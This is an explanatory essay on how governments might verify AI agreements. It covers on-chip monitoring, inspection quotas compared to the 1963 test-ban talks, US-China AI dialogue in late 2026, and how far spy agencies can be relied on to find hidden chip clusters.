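The monitoring equipment isn't ready. Baker and colleagues estimate that precise monitoring might need one device per chip, or millions of devices in total, although one per rack would be enough if the overseer accepted larger errors. Harack and colleagues think some devices outside the chips could be ready after several months of concentrated work. New features inside the chips would take years to spread.

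This equipment works only where somebody has installed it. Harack and colleagues imagine a perfect system that covers 80% of a country's AI hardware. They say that how much the remaining 20% should worry the other side depends on why the countries made the agreement. If the aim is to stop any large secret project, 20% is probably far too much to leave unwatched. The overseer would still need intelligence to find undeclared sites and tell inspectors where to go.

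An overseer can respond to a doubtful report in stages before making any accusation. Baker and colleagues suggest that it could ask for clarification, then carry out a focused investigation, then demand more intrusive checks or a temporary shutdown of the chips, and finally impose partial penalties. A country without an agreement can also ask questions, but the other side has no duty to answer.

Spying can also affect how much inspectors are allowed to see. Harack and colleagues observe that if foreign agencies had already learned everything an inspection might accidentally reveal, the host would lose nothing by allowing it. Daley, by contrast, expects that a foreign agency could combine harmless-looking compliance data with satellite images and hiring records to work out how fast a laboratory is progressing. Daley's scenario seems more likely, since spies rarely know everything and an inspection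 could reveal what they don't.

### Three inspections or seven

Even with good instruments, governments have to decide how much doubt they will accept. In the test-ban talks of 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and Daley points out that neither came from a technical expert.

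The two sides of the American debate also used the same science differently. A bomb that explodes in a large enough underground cavity produces a weaker seismic signal, but how much this would help a country cheat depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces it would leave. Opponents of a ban could choose the assumptions that made cheating easiest and insist that any remaining possibility of it was unacceptable, while supporters could stress how hard it would be and what would happen to a country that was caught.

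The number of inspections matters in practice. In the earlier example, acting on every report produced about six false alarms a year, so seven inspections would cover those and one real project. If the overseer could make only three inspections and chose them at random from the seven alarms, it would visit the real project 43% of the time. Whether that is good enough depends on what a missed project would do and what the inspections would reveal.

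Governments have often accepted much more doubt than this. According to Uppsala University (2026), nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight, which it calls a political choice. Harack and colleagues contrast the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. The biological treaty has no verification system, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. States spent decades working out how to verify a chemical weapons ban before they agreed to one. Governments that expect AI to decide the balance of power would probably be at least as demanding as they were about chemical weapons.

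They could also keep raising their demands. Daley describes a loop in which a country limits inspections because it fears spying, its rival becomes less certain, and opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand more intrusive inspections, which increase the fear of spying. If a real spying operation were exposed during the talks, that fear would presumably grow too.

Daley proposes slowing this loop by having the countries test monitoring methods together before their negotiating positions harden. A group of seismologists and other experts did similar work for the later nuclear test-ban treaty, but it took them two decades. Rounds of testing for AI would need to be much shorter.

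### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

The United States and China have started to discuss AI risks, but they have no agreement that either could verify. Before President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, top American officials doubted that anyone could credibly enforce or verify a deal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington*. President Trump's team was divided over whether to negotiate. Around the same time, China's spy chief published a warning that runaway AI could threaten the Communist Party's control. One American official said the warning reflected private thinking in Xi's government.

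At the summit, the United States and China agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and to open a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

War on the Rocks (2026) points out that neither arrangement includes verification or enforcement, and compares both to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. Such channels can prevent misunderstandings. In October 2016, President Obama used the hotline to warn President Putin about election interference. But a hotline carries only what each side chooses to send, so it won't reveal a laboratory that one side is hiding.

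In November the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue would also involve sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing them might help both countries recognise dangerous models, but only among those they choose to test.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, and that the dispute over American chip exports continued. Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included that promise. Without a text, it isn't clear what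 a verifier would have to check.

Researchers have gone further than the two governments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November, discusses how the United States and China might verify each other's commitments. It covers three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. It argues that verification could widen the scope for cooperation, but cautions that some methods are much less mature than others. Finding arrangements that both countries could accept would take more research and testing, as well as talks with officials and industry.

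For now, each government can learn about the other's secret projects only from its own spies and public information. Covert access is therefore already close to being the sole basis for some judgements, which is the role it is least suited to.

### When to rely on spies more, or less

How much weight covert access can bear depends mostly on the size of the dangerous project. If the project needs 100,000 chips and a new building, it will probably leave traces in satellite images, customs records and company accounts, and many people will know about it. A government could then give a fair amount of weight to intelligence, including a report that no project was found. If 1,000 chips in an ordinary building are enough, the agency may have to depend on someone revealing the project. With only the 30% method from the earlier example, the agency would have about a 23% chance of finding a nine-month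 project before it ended.

The number of possible projects also matters. If there are five hidden projects and an agency has a 63% chance of finding each one, it has only about a 10% chance of finding them all. That may be acceptable if one missed project would do limited harm, but not if any one of them could cause a catastrophe.

The government also needs enough warning to act. Harack and colleagues compare this warning time with nuclear *breakout time*, roughly how long a country would need to build a weapon, which affects how often inspectors must check. If an AI project would take two years to become dangerous, a slow agency might still be useful. Daley warns that finding a forbidden training run after somebody has copied the finished model gives a government information but no warning. Late discovery could still help the government prepare its defences, but the government might no longer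 be able to contain the model.

A government with no inspections, registry or monitoring devices has to rely on whatever its spies can find, but it can match its response to the quality of the evidence. A single unconfirmed report may be enough to justify asking a question or strengthening computer security, since either would do little harm if the report was wrong. The government would need much better evidence to justify sabotage. Once inspectors can enter a suspect site, the government has less reason to act on a spy's word alone.

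Agencies could also measure how often they miss hidden clusters. An ally could secretly set up 5,000 chips in an old factory and see how long it takes American analysts to find them. One test would prove little, and an ally might hide the chips less carefully than a hostile defence ministry would. But if the analysts repeatedly failed to find such clusters within nine months, their government would have good reason not to trust a report that a rival had none.
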